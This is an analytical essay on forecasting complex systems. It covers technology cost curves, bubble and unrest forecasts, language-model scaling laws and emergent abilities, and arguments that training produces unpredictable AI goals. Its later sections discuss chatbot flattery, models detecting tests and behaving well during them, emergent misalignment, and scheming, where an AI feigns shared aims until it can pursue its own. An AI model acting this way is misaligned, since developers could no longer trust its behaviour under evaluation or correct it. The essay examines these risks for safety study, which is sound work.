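The $\tau$ term comes from future surprises and the $\tau^2/m$ term from misjudging the trend. With $m = 5$, the squared error is $1.2K^2$ after one year and $30K^2$ after ten, so the typical error is five times as large after ten years as after one.

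To test this, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past starting years, using only the previous six years of a technology's costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by assuming that part of each year's unexpected change in cost carries over into the next year, with the same fraction for all technologies.

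The 6,391 forecasts are not independent, since many cover overlapping years and 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals. A more serious problem is that Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the 1970s would not have known to leave it out. The test is therefore good evidence that costs keep falling steadily in technologies that improve, but it provides little evidence about which technologies will improve.

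They also made a real forecast. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. Their method gives a central forecast for 2025 of about 25 cents in 2013 money, with a 95% range from about 5 cents to \$1.27. Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly 10 cents in 2025, or about 7 cents in 2013 money. The central forecast was more than three times too high, but a forecast of no change would have been about eleven times too high. The outcome fell inside the range, but the range was so wide that most plausible outcomes would have.

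In 2022, Rupert Way, Farmer and colleagues used related methods to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and the electrolysers that make hydrogen. Those forecasts run for decades, so it is too early to judge their overall accuracy.

Experience curves predict costs from cumulative production, and the natural alternative is to predict them from a time trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two and finds that experience curves do only slightly better. When production grows at a steady rate, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, so both methods predict nearly the same costs. The forecasting record therefore supports the claim that progress is steady much more than the claim that producing more causes costs to fall.

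Even so, this is the strongest of the five records. The rule has few adjustable parameters, and Farmer and Lafond could measure how large its errors tend to be. But they needed decades of cost data for dozens of technologies to learn how far to trust their forecasts, and nobody has a comparable record of the goals of advanced AI systems.

### Sealed forecasts of financial bubbles

Didier Sornette, a physicist who has studied both earthquakes and markets, called the idea that complex systems are generally unpredictable "misguided and dangerous" in his contribution to *On Rogers Hollingsworth and Karl H. Müller* (2008). He argued that large transitions can be predictable even when the details are not, and cited Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata in support.

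His theory of bubbles is that investors copy one another, so a rising price attracts buyers who push it up faster still. This growth cannot last, and the price is supposed to oscillate more and more quickly as the end approaches. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, express this as

$$\ln P = A + B|t-t_c|^{\alpha} + C|t-t_c|^{\alpha}\cos\left[\omega \ln|t-t_c| + \phi\right],$$

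where $P$ is the price, $t$ is the time and $t_c$ is the most likely end of the bubble. The other six letters are also adjustable, which makes seven parameters. Each week the group scanned thousands of price series for stretches that fitted the formula well.

From November 2009, the group wrote each forecast in a file and published only the file's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It promised to reveal its failures as well as its successes, and released the files six months later. This is an excellent way to stop forecasters from changing or hiding their forecasts.

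But it did not define success in advance, and the end of a bubble could be a crash or just slower growth. Sornette and colleagues counted two of the first four forecasts, for Brazilian shares and for gold, as successes. In Brazil, the largest fall, of 11%, came about two weeks after the widest forecast window closed, but they argued that growth had stopped within the window. The other two forecasts were for a European bond index and cotton. The bond index had changed course before they published. Cotton fell by 12% within its window and then recovered most of the loss. They called the cotton forecast a partial success, while noting that cotton had fallen by similar amounts in the previous year. If falls of that size were common, a forecaster could have predicted one without any theory.

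Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, covered 27 assets in a later batch and gave likely end dates for bubbles in 25 of them. Using a score they described as "somewhat subjective", they gave the top mark to at least 15 of the 25 forecasts. But at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data behind the forecasts. Markets around the world were moving together, so the 15 successes are closer to one independent success than to 15. The group did not compare its forecasts with a rule that warns about every asset whose price has risen very steeply. That would be a fair comparison, because crashes are more common after such rises.

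Earlier forecasts show how failed predictions can go unmentioned. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues disclosed that Sornette had privately forecast a crash in Japanese government bonds for the end of May 1995. One of them bought \$1 million of options that would pay off if prices fell. No crash came, and they avoided a loss only by trading carefully. Supporters of the method later publicised a correct forecast of the market fall of October 1997 without mentioning the Japanese bonds. *Reply to Johansen's comment* rejects an argument that a gradual fall in bond prices should count as the predicted crash.

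The reasoning behind the 1997 forecast also implied a low that never came, as Laloux and colleagues point out. The gaps between successive lows in the American share index had roughly halved each time, from 403 days to 182 and then to 97, so the next gap should have been about 48 days, and it was 44. Another low should then have followed about 20 days later.

A public forecast from August 2002 failed more clearly. In *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent*, Sornette and Zhou predicted that American shares would rise until about the start of 2003, then fall sharply until the first half of 2004. Instead, the S&P 500 rose through most of 2003 and was about a fifth higher in mid-2004 than when they made the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been closer. In *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"*, Zhou and Sornette then concluded that the predicted pattern had ended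 when the index was measured in dollars but was "still alive" in pounds, euros or gold.

### Why a flexible model earns less credit

The bubble formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price histories, including ones with no bubble. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) applies the formula to simulated data and finds that it fits very well even when the pattern is absent. A test that only counted oscillations wrongly detected the pattern in 60% of the pure-noise series. Adding checks for statistical significance removed these false alarms, so the formula has some use, but a close fit alone is almost no evidence of a bubble.

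The same flexibility weakens forecasts. When several settings fit the past about equally well, they can give different dates for the crash, and one of those dates may be right by luck. After a miss, a forecaster can also add a parameter, change the currency or widen the meaning of "crash". If a model could have accommodated almost any outcome, the actual outcome is weak evidence for it. Farmer and Lafond's rule has only two numbers for each technology, its trend and the size of its surprises, plus the one number that all technologies share. Its success counts for more because it could have failed on dozens of technologies.

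### Turchin's decade of instability

Peter Turchin, who began as a population biologist, builds mathematical models of history. In 2010 he wrote in *Nature*, "The next decade is likely to be a period of growing instability", referring to the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain that the forecast came from a model of political stress:

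$$\Psi = \text{MMP} \times \text{EMP} \times \text{SFD}.$$

MMP measures the potential for mass protest and rises when wages lag behind output per person, when more people live in cities and when people in their twenties make up more of the population. EMP measures competition within the elite and rises when there are more rich or ambitious people for each high income or government post. SFD is the national debt as a share of output, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Because the model multiplies the three terms, a 50% rise in each would make $\Psi$ about 3.4 times as large.

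Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against an archive of political events that ran to 2018. They found that riots and anti-government demonstrations in the United States both became about ten times as frequent after 2010. They found a similar pattern in Britain and judged the forecast accurate.

Turchin deserves some credit for getting the direction right, but his published sentence did not specify which events would count as "growing instability", how many there would have to be or how large an increase would be enough. Strikes, assassinations, contested elections and peaceful marches might all have qualified. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots in the United States, so someone who expected violence and someone who expected marches could both have felt vindicated. Because the forecast included the word "likely", even a calm decade would not have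 strictly contradicted it. Turchin could have made a sharper forecast in 2010 by naming the archive and predicting, for example, that it would record at least twice as many American riots in 2015–2019 as in 2005–2009.

Turchin and Korotayev reply that the forecast was not a projection of current trends, because instability had been declining before 2010. They add that many commentators expected the peace to last. This is a good answer to the objection that Turchin merely extrapolated. They also argue that a theory of slow pressures should be judged over a decade, since nobody can predict the event that triggers an outbreak. That is reasonable, but a forecast for a decade can still include a number.

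Their reply does not address other simple ways to predict the rise. Instability was unusually low in 2010, so a forecaster who expected a return to the average would also have predicted an increase. Turchin had separately described a 50-year cycle with American peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which puts the next peak around 2020 without considering wages, elites or debt. Turchin and Korotayev say they left this cycle out of the model to keep it simple, but we cannot tell from the successful forecast which of the two explanations is right. Unrest also rose after 2010 in France, Italy and Spain, for which they had no fully developed models. The same pressures may have been building everywhere, or a shared shock such as the 2008 financial crisis may have been responsible.

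### Food prices and riots

The most precise forecast about unrest used a single threshold for food prices. In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa*, Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011) compared the dates of food riots and uprisings with a monthly United Nations index of world food prices. In their simple model, poor people in countries that import food depend on the government for affordable food, so when prices pass a threshold, any incident can set off mass protest. They put the threshold at 210 on the index.

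Lagi and colleagues chose that number after the riots of 2008 and the Arab Spring of 2011, so those events cannot test it. They did send the US government a report on 13 December 2010 warning that food prices could cause unrest. Four days later, a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, which triggered the Arab Spring. But by the researchers' own account, the report identified a general risk. Anyone who remembered that high prices had accompanied riots in 2008 could have given the same warning when prices climbed again.

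Their statistics also depend on what counts as one event. Assuming that each food riot was independent, they calculated a probability of less than one in ten million that so many would fall above the threshold by chance. But riots spread from place to place, and high prices affect many countries at once. When they treated the whole Arab Spring as one event, the probability of it coinciding with high prices by chance was just under 6%. They attributed the riots that happened when prices were low to local causes such as floods.

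The threshold did produce a testable forecast. Lagi and colleagues expected the underlying trend in prices to cross 210 in July 2012, or in 2013 after adjusting for inflation, and unrest to persist and spread from then on. The index stayed near the threshold in 2012 and 2013 but had fallen well below it by 2015. This counts against their price forecast more than against the threshold, which concerns only what happens when prices are high. *South African Riots* (2013), by the same research group, later linked unrest in South Africa to food prices. Testing the threshold properly would still require counting the high-price months without riots and the riots in low-price months, using a list of countries and a definition of a riot fixed beforehand.

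### The forecasts people forget

These five records are among the best known, so they may make such forecasts look more reliable than they are. If 100 researchers each make a forecast that has a 10% chance of coming true by luck, about ten will succeed, and journalists and colleagues will remember those ten. The failure in Japanese bonds became public only because someone who had bet on the forecast decided to write about it.

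Nobody appears to have compiled all of complexity scientists' forecasts, including the failures. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* reviews one branch of the field, the mathematical study of history that Turchin helped found. Of 35 works centred on the theory behind the 2010 forecast, only two set out to test it, and one of those was Turchin and Korotayev's own retrospective. The field's success rate is therefore unknown, and anyone estimating a probability from its track record has to guess how many failures are missing.

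## Scaling laws and sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have made two claims about how language models change as they grow, and the claims at first seem to conflict. One is that a model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve, which developers can extend to a larger model before they train it. The other is that particular abilities appear suddenly, at sizes nobody can predict. Developers keep training larger models, so researchers have had many chances to test both claims.

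### The power law for prediction error

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers measure the model's error. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. If a model gave one correct token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.1, the two values are 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.50.

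Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power law in three quantities: the number of adjustable weights (parameters), the amount of training data, and the amount of computation, or compute. For compute $C$ the law is

$$L(C) \propto C^{-\alpha},$$

with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} = 0.89$, an 11% reduction. A loss of 2.00 would become 1.78, which means that the typical probability given to the correct token rises from 13.5% to 16.9%. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute.

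Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the number and width of a network's layers made little difference. Physicists had hoped to find that the behavior of sandpiles and earthquakes also depended little on such details.

The loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Later versions of the law therefore include a floor, $L_\infty$:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

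More compute reduces only the part of the loss above the floor. With a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute would lower a loss of 2.00 only to 1.97. In practice, though, researchers who add a floor to the curve also get a larger exponent. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a curve as a local empirical model because different experiments can give different slopes.

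### Two corrections

Kaplan and colleagues also used their law to work out how developers should divide additional compute between model size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they recommended scaling model size with compute to the 0.73 power and data with compute to the 0.27 power. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data.

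Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on four times as much data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

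Part of the disagreement came from the training schedules. Developers normally reduce the size of weight adjustments as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues took many of their figures for short runs from the middle of longer ones, before this reduction was complete, so the losses were too high. Although their power law fitted the data well, it led to poor advice.

The new analysis contained a mistake of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues had used three methods, one of which fitted the formula

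$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the published constants had introduced a further bias. The stated margins of error were also impossibly narrow. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500.

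Because of these errors, the published constants give an optimal model size of about 32 billion parameters for Chinchilla's compute budget, while the corrected ones give about 72 billion, close to Chinchilla's actual size. The corrected formula also agrees with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise finds that the main advice still holds.

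### How far ahead the forecasts reach

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had forecast the model's final loss from runs using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. That is a large extrapolation, but companies have more reason to publish successful forecasts than failed ones.

*Predict before you train* (2026) gives a fuller account of a test, though on particle-physics data instead of language. The researchers fitted a scaling law to small models and then trained five larger ones, the largest with 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit. The forecasts of loss were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at worst. Small percentage errors are easier to achieve when loss changes slowly. But if loss followed a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a forecast of no change would be 26% too high after a hundredfold increase in compute, so an error below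 1% would still show real skill.

Other results are less encouraging. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fits their complete data set well. But when the formula was fitted only to runs that used less compute, its forecasts for runs that used more got worse as the gap in compute grew. The paper tests gaps of up to 50 times.

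Scaling forecasts unavoidably lose some accuracy. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further a forecaster extends the curve. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast for the part of the loss above the floor is off by about 5% at 100 times the compute and 10% at 10,000 times.

A scaling law also assumes that developers keep training models in much the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend over time would have badly underestimated the later models.

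This does not refute the scaling law, which relates loss to compute, not to time. Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted the losses against compute, to help show whether the company had used more compute or found better methods. The change in slope could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss, a possibility that the philosopher Toby Ord raised and that Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but notes that the sample of code was small.

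A scaling law makes a prediction of the second kind, in Lorenz's terms, because it predicts the loss if a developer spends a given amount on a given method. It cannot predict when someone will invent a better method.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described abilities that do not improve smoothly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose steeply in the larger versions.

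If models generally behave this way, that supports the complexity argument, because a developer could test every small model thoroughly and still be surprised by a larger one.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent. If the examiner gives credit only for a perfect answer, the success rate is $p^{10}$:

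| Accuracy on each step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

When accuracy on each step of a ten-step task rises from 0.8 to 0.95, success on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. The earlier rise from 0.5 to 0.7 was larger, but it would hardly show on a graph of whole-task scores. Small tests make early progress even harder to see. A model with a success rate of 0.1% will score zero on a test of 100 problems about nine times in ten, and so appear to have no ability.

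Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results using scores that give partial credit and found mostly smooth improvement. They allowed that some jumps in ability could be genuine, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) points out.

The reply works well against the idea that something inside the model must have changed abruptly, but less well against the claim that people will be surprised. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure what a model can do in the world, because a password with one wrong digit fails and a program with one wrong line may not run. To forecast a jump in such a score, a developer would need to know beforehand which steps the task requires and how quickly accuracy on them is improving. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also objects that changing the score does not make every jump disappear.

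### What should count as emergence

Both sides of this dispute treat emergence as sudden or surprising improvement. Krakauer and colleagues instead require a shorter description that still predicts behaviour, and by that standard a steep graph does not show that an ability is emergent. Researchers might show that addition is emergent by finding that the model represents digits and carries, and that these few variables predict its answers, including its mistakes, without reference to individual weights.

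Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving more problems with fewer resources. A model that needed more parameters and data for every new skill might have emergent abilities without emergent intelligence.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if nobody could predict it from smaller models. For Krakauer and colleagues, an emergent ability comes with a short description that makes the model easier to predict, which reverses the usual implication for safety. Only the first definition supports an argument from "emergence" to unpredictability, so a writer who makes that argument has to say which definition they are using.

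### How often task performance is predictable

The arithmetic of ten-step tasks shows how a smooth trend could produce a jump, but not how common jumps are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. They tested whether performance improved smoothly enough as loss fell that a simple transformation would turn the trend into a straight line. It did for 18 of the tasks (39%).

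Forecasts failed on the other 28 tasks in different ways. As the loss fell, performance on some tasks got worse, or improved and then got worse. On others it was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before suddenly improving. Sudden abilities are only one of several reasons forecasts fail.

Small choices by researchers could also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found noticeably different patterns in three. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell irregularly in one study and improved steadily in the other, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. On one reading task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which set of training data seemed better.

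The 39% figure probably understates how predictable tasks can be. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and small models often do little better than guessing, so there is no trend to find. In one of the two studies, a test of yes-or-no questions seemed to have no trend only because the study's models covered a narrow range of losses. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

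Forecasting methods have already improved. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple law relating benchmark accuracy directly to compute can also work. But an average error of two points can hide a large error on one task, and that task may be the one that matters for safety.

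Results from earlier models were a good guide to GPT-4's performance on one task but not on another. OpenAI forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The other task was to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of whether it had paid off. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

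### What the loss leaves out

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety limits. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he described a larger gap in what loss covers, since it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results.

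The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the figures behind Kaplan's argument. The capability index combines scores from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A limit based on loss could therefore block GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

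These few models were chosen to make a point, but a broader comparison supports it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equal loss, the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best public models improved overall. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

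The index is itself an average, and its pace has also changed. The research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results and checked how well each predicted data not used to fit it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures of ability. A forecaster who extended the earlier trends would have missed this speed-up, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

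### Forecasting the average and the particular

A language model's loss can fall smoothly even if the model gains individual skills suddenly. Suppose the loss depends on 10,000 small skills, each learned abruptly at a different model size. Learning any one skill would barely change the loss, so the loss would fall smoothly as long as the jumps were spread out. A developer could forecast it accurately without knowing which skill would come next. Nobody has shown that language models learn in exactly this way, but the example shows why being able to forecast loss is little help in predicting a given ability.

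Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making a similar point about OpenAI's published losses, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI did forecast performance on programming problems, so the remark isn't true of every ability, but it describes the field fairly. Developers can forecast the average loss quite well while their methods stay the same. They can forecast only some abilities, and often can't tell beforehand which ones they will miss.

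Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and benchmarks measure how well it performs tasks when asked. Neither tracks the model's goals, so a model that aims to be accurate and one that aims to please raters could have the same scores on both. A developer also couldn't use a loss curve to detect emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data.

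One comparison in Kaplan's article bears more directly on alignment. Anthropic ran automated checks for misaligned behaviour on four models that had gone through the same later training. According to 机器之心, the score fell from 3.19 for the model with the weakest pre-training to 2.67 for the one with the strongest (lower is better). Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because the best-scoring model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Four models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and a model that detects a test may behave well in it whatever its goals are.

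## The argument that training produces unpredictable goals

Since neither loss nor benchmark scores track a model's goals, anyone who wants to predict those goals needs an account of how training produces them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, set out theirs in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book with a long online supplement. They conclude that an AI far more capable than people would have alien goals and would kill everyone while pursuing them. The part about goals runs roughly as follows:

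1. Many different inner drives would make an AI behave in the same way during training.
2. Training strengthens whichever drives improve the AI's behaviour soonest, whether or not the developers had them in mind.
3. Drives that agree in training lead to different behaviour once the AI has more ability and more options.
4. So nobody can predict what a mature AI will want.
5. What it wants will almost certainly conflict with what people want.

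The book describes a mature AI's preferences as "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", a passage Hanson quotes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*.

### Barns, squirrels and ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly by example. On one page of the supplement, an AI learns to paint a barn red. It might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, any of which would get the barn painted.

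Another supplement page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses squirrels to explain why simple drives tend to arise instead of deliberate plans. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and reproduce. But it would need to understand winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any animal like them could think that way. A blind urge to hoard was much easier for natural selection to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares think simple drives are also easier to produce by gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights. It strengthens whatever improves behaviour now, even if that builds in a drive nobody intended.

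Human taste shows how preferences formed under one set of conditions can lead to unexpected choices under another. Sweet food used to be nutritious, so genes that made sugar pleasant helped people survive. People today have many more options, and they make ice cream and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew what early humans needed to eat might have guessed that their descendants would like sweet and fatty things, but would probably not have predicted ice cream.

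Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that today's chatbots have a drive of this kind to flatter people, because training often rewarded flattery. They write that "things are going to get complex and go off the rails" whatever the details turn out to be, but they don't insist that future AI will go wrong in exactly the way the squirrel example suggests.

### How much training narrows the possibilities

Many drives can fit the same training, but developers can reduce the number by varying the tasks. If the barn painter must also paint a shed grey, at night, with nobody watching, then a liking for bright colours or for approving looks no longer gives the painter a reason to do the work.

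More variety doesn't help when the rewards are wrong. Suppose human raters prefer a flattering but false answer in 2 cases out of 100. In the other 98, a model that aims to help and a model that aims to please would give the same answer. The two models differ only in those 2 cases, where the raters reward the one that aims to please. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on many points, shares this worry. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects training to favour a model that predicts how its rewards come about over one that has picked up a general habit of niceness.

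However, this failure is predictable. Yudkowsky and Soares write that models are learning to seek approval "just as theory has predicted for decades". If so, flattery is evidence both that training produces wrong goals and that people can sometimes predict which ones.

Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's review, made a similar point about ice cream. An animal with a limited brain has to recognise food by a few cues, so we should expect new products that match those cues to appeal to it. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning doesn't work for poetry, chess or monasticism, which nobody could have derived from natural selection. Both are probably right. Developers can look out for the kinds of failure they understand, but some other failures will surprise them.

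The squirrel example also depends on squirrels having had the urge to hoard before they could plan. A language model learns what helpfulness, honesty and flattery are from human text before developers reward it for acting as an assistant. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay written in reply to the book, argues that gradient descent is far better than evolution at instilling complex concepts. The essay acknowledges that a model can understand a goal without having it, but simple drives no longer develop before the capacity for more complex goals, as they did in squirrels.

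The claim that drives come apart when options widen has better support. Contraception separated sex from reproduction, and sperm banks, which offer a man the chance of hundreds of children, have no queues outside. Yudkowsky and Soares once asked people online whether they would pay \$1 to have one of their chromosomes placed in each of a million children, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,700 children. About 49% of more than 1,500 people said no. (They advise readers not to take the poll very seriously.)

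Evolution could not correct people's drives when contraception arrived, because selection takes many generations. Developers can keep training a model as its abilities grow, and Christiano expects them to, so the model would not go in one step from a narrow training environment to a world full of new options. But he accepts that this safeguard could fail, because at some level of ability an AI with almost any goal would behave well in training to keep its influence. Developers would then learn nothing about its goal from further training.

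### From "unpredictable" to "almost surely unaligned"

The outcome that matters can be predictable even when the details aren't. For example, we can predict the temperature of a heated office without predicting how its air will move. Similarly, an AI could have thousands of tastes that nobody could foresee and still reliably let people correct it.

To conclude that the AI will almost surely be unaligned, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, that acceptable goals make up a tiny share of the likely ones. The word "likely" is important here. Suppose a share $s$ of the possible goals is acceptable, and training makes each acceptable goal $w$ times as probable as each unacceptable one. The probability that the AI ends up with an acceptable goal is

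$$P = \frac{sw}{sw + (1-s)}.$$

| Share of goals that are acceptable | $w = 1$ | $w = 100$ | $w = 10{,}000$ | $w = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

With the same count of goals, an acceptable AI can therefore be almost impossible or almost certain. A value of a million for $w$ is less extreme than it looks, because if 20 independent kinds of training situation each halved the odds of the unacceptable goals, together they would reduce those odds by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million. But if a bad goal leads to exactly the same behaviour in training as a good one, training on that behaviour cannot lower its odds. The important probability is therefore that of the bad goals that training cannot detect, and nobody has measured it.

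It isn't even clear how to count goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, and the puzzle is to find the probability that a straight line drawn across the circle at random is longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at a right angle at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until the procedure is specified, and for an AI's goals the procedure is training.

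### The comparison with overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) had already criticized this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can safely pursue its own. Carlsmith had argued that because a schemer could have almost any goal, there are more ways to be a schemer than to be honest, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce schemers.

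Belrose and Pope replied that the same logic predicts that neural networks never learn anything general. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit all 992 examples is

$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}.$$

A rule picked at random from these would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 tries. Yet trained networks learn to add. They can also learn the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than guessing on new data. Ordinary training produced a network that was close to these bad ones but 98.5% accurate on new data.

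Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's weights instead of the rules those settings produce. Different settings can produce the same rule, and simple rules have many more settings than complicated ones. In a network with 30 on-off switches, for example, a simple rule that fixes only 10 of them leaves 20 free, so about a million settings produce it, while a rule that fixes all 30 has just one. Someone who counts settings would therefore expect networks to learn simple patterns such as addition. Byrnes thinks the counting argument for wrong goals still holds, because an AI that can plan would behave well in training under nearly any goal, and helpfulness is only one of very many possible goals.

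Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities adds once their simplicity determines how probable each one is. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its probability of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true probability is close to 0.6.

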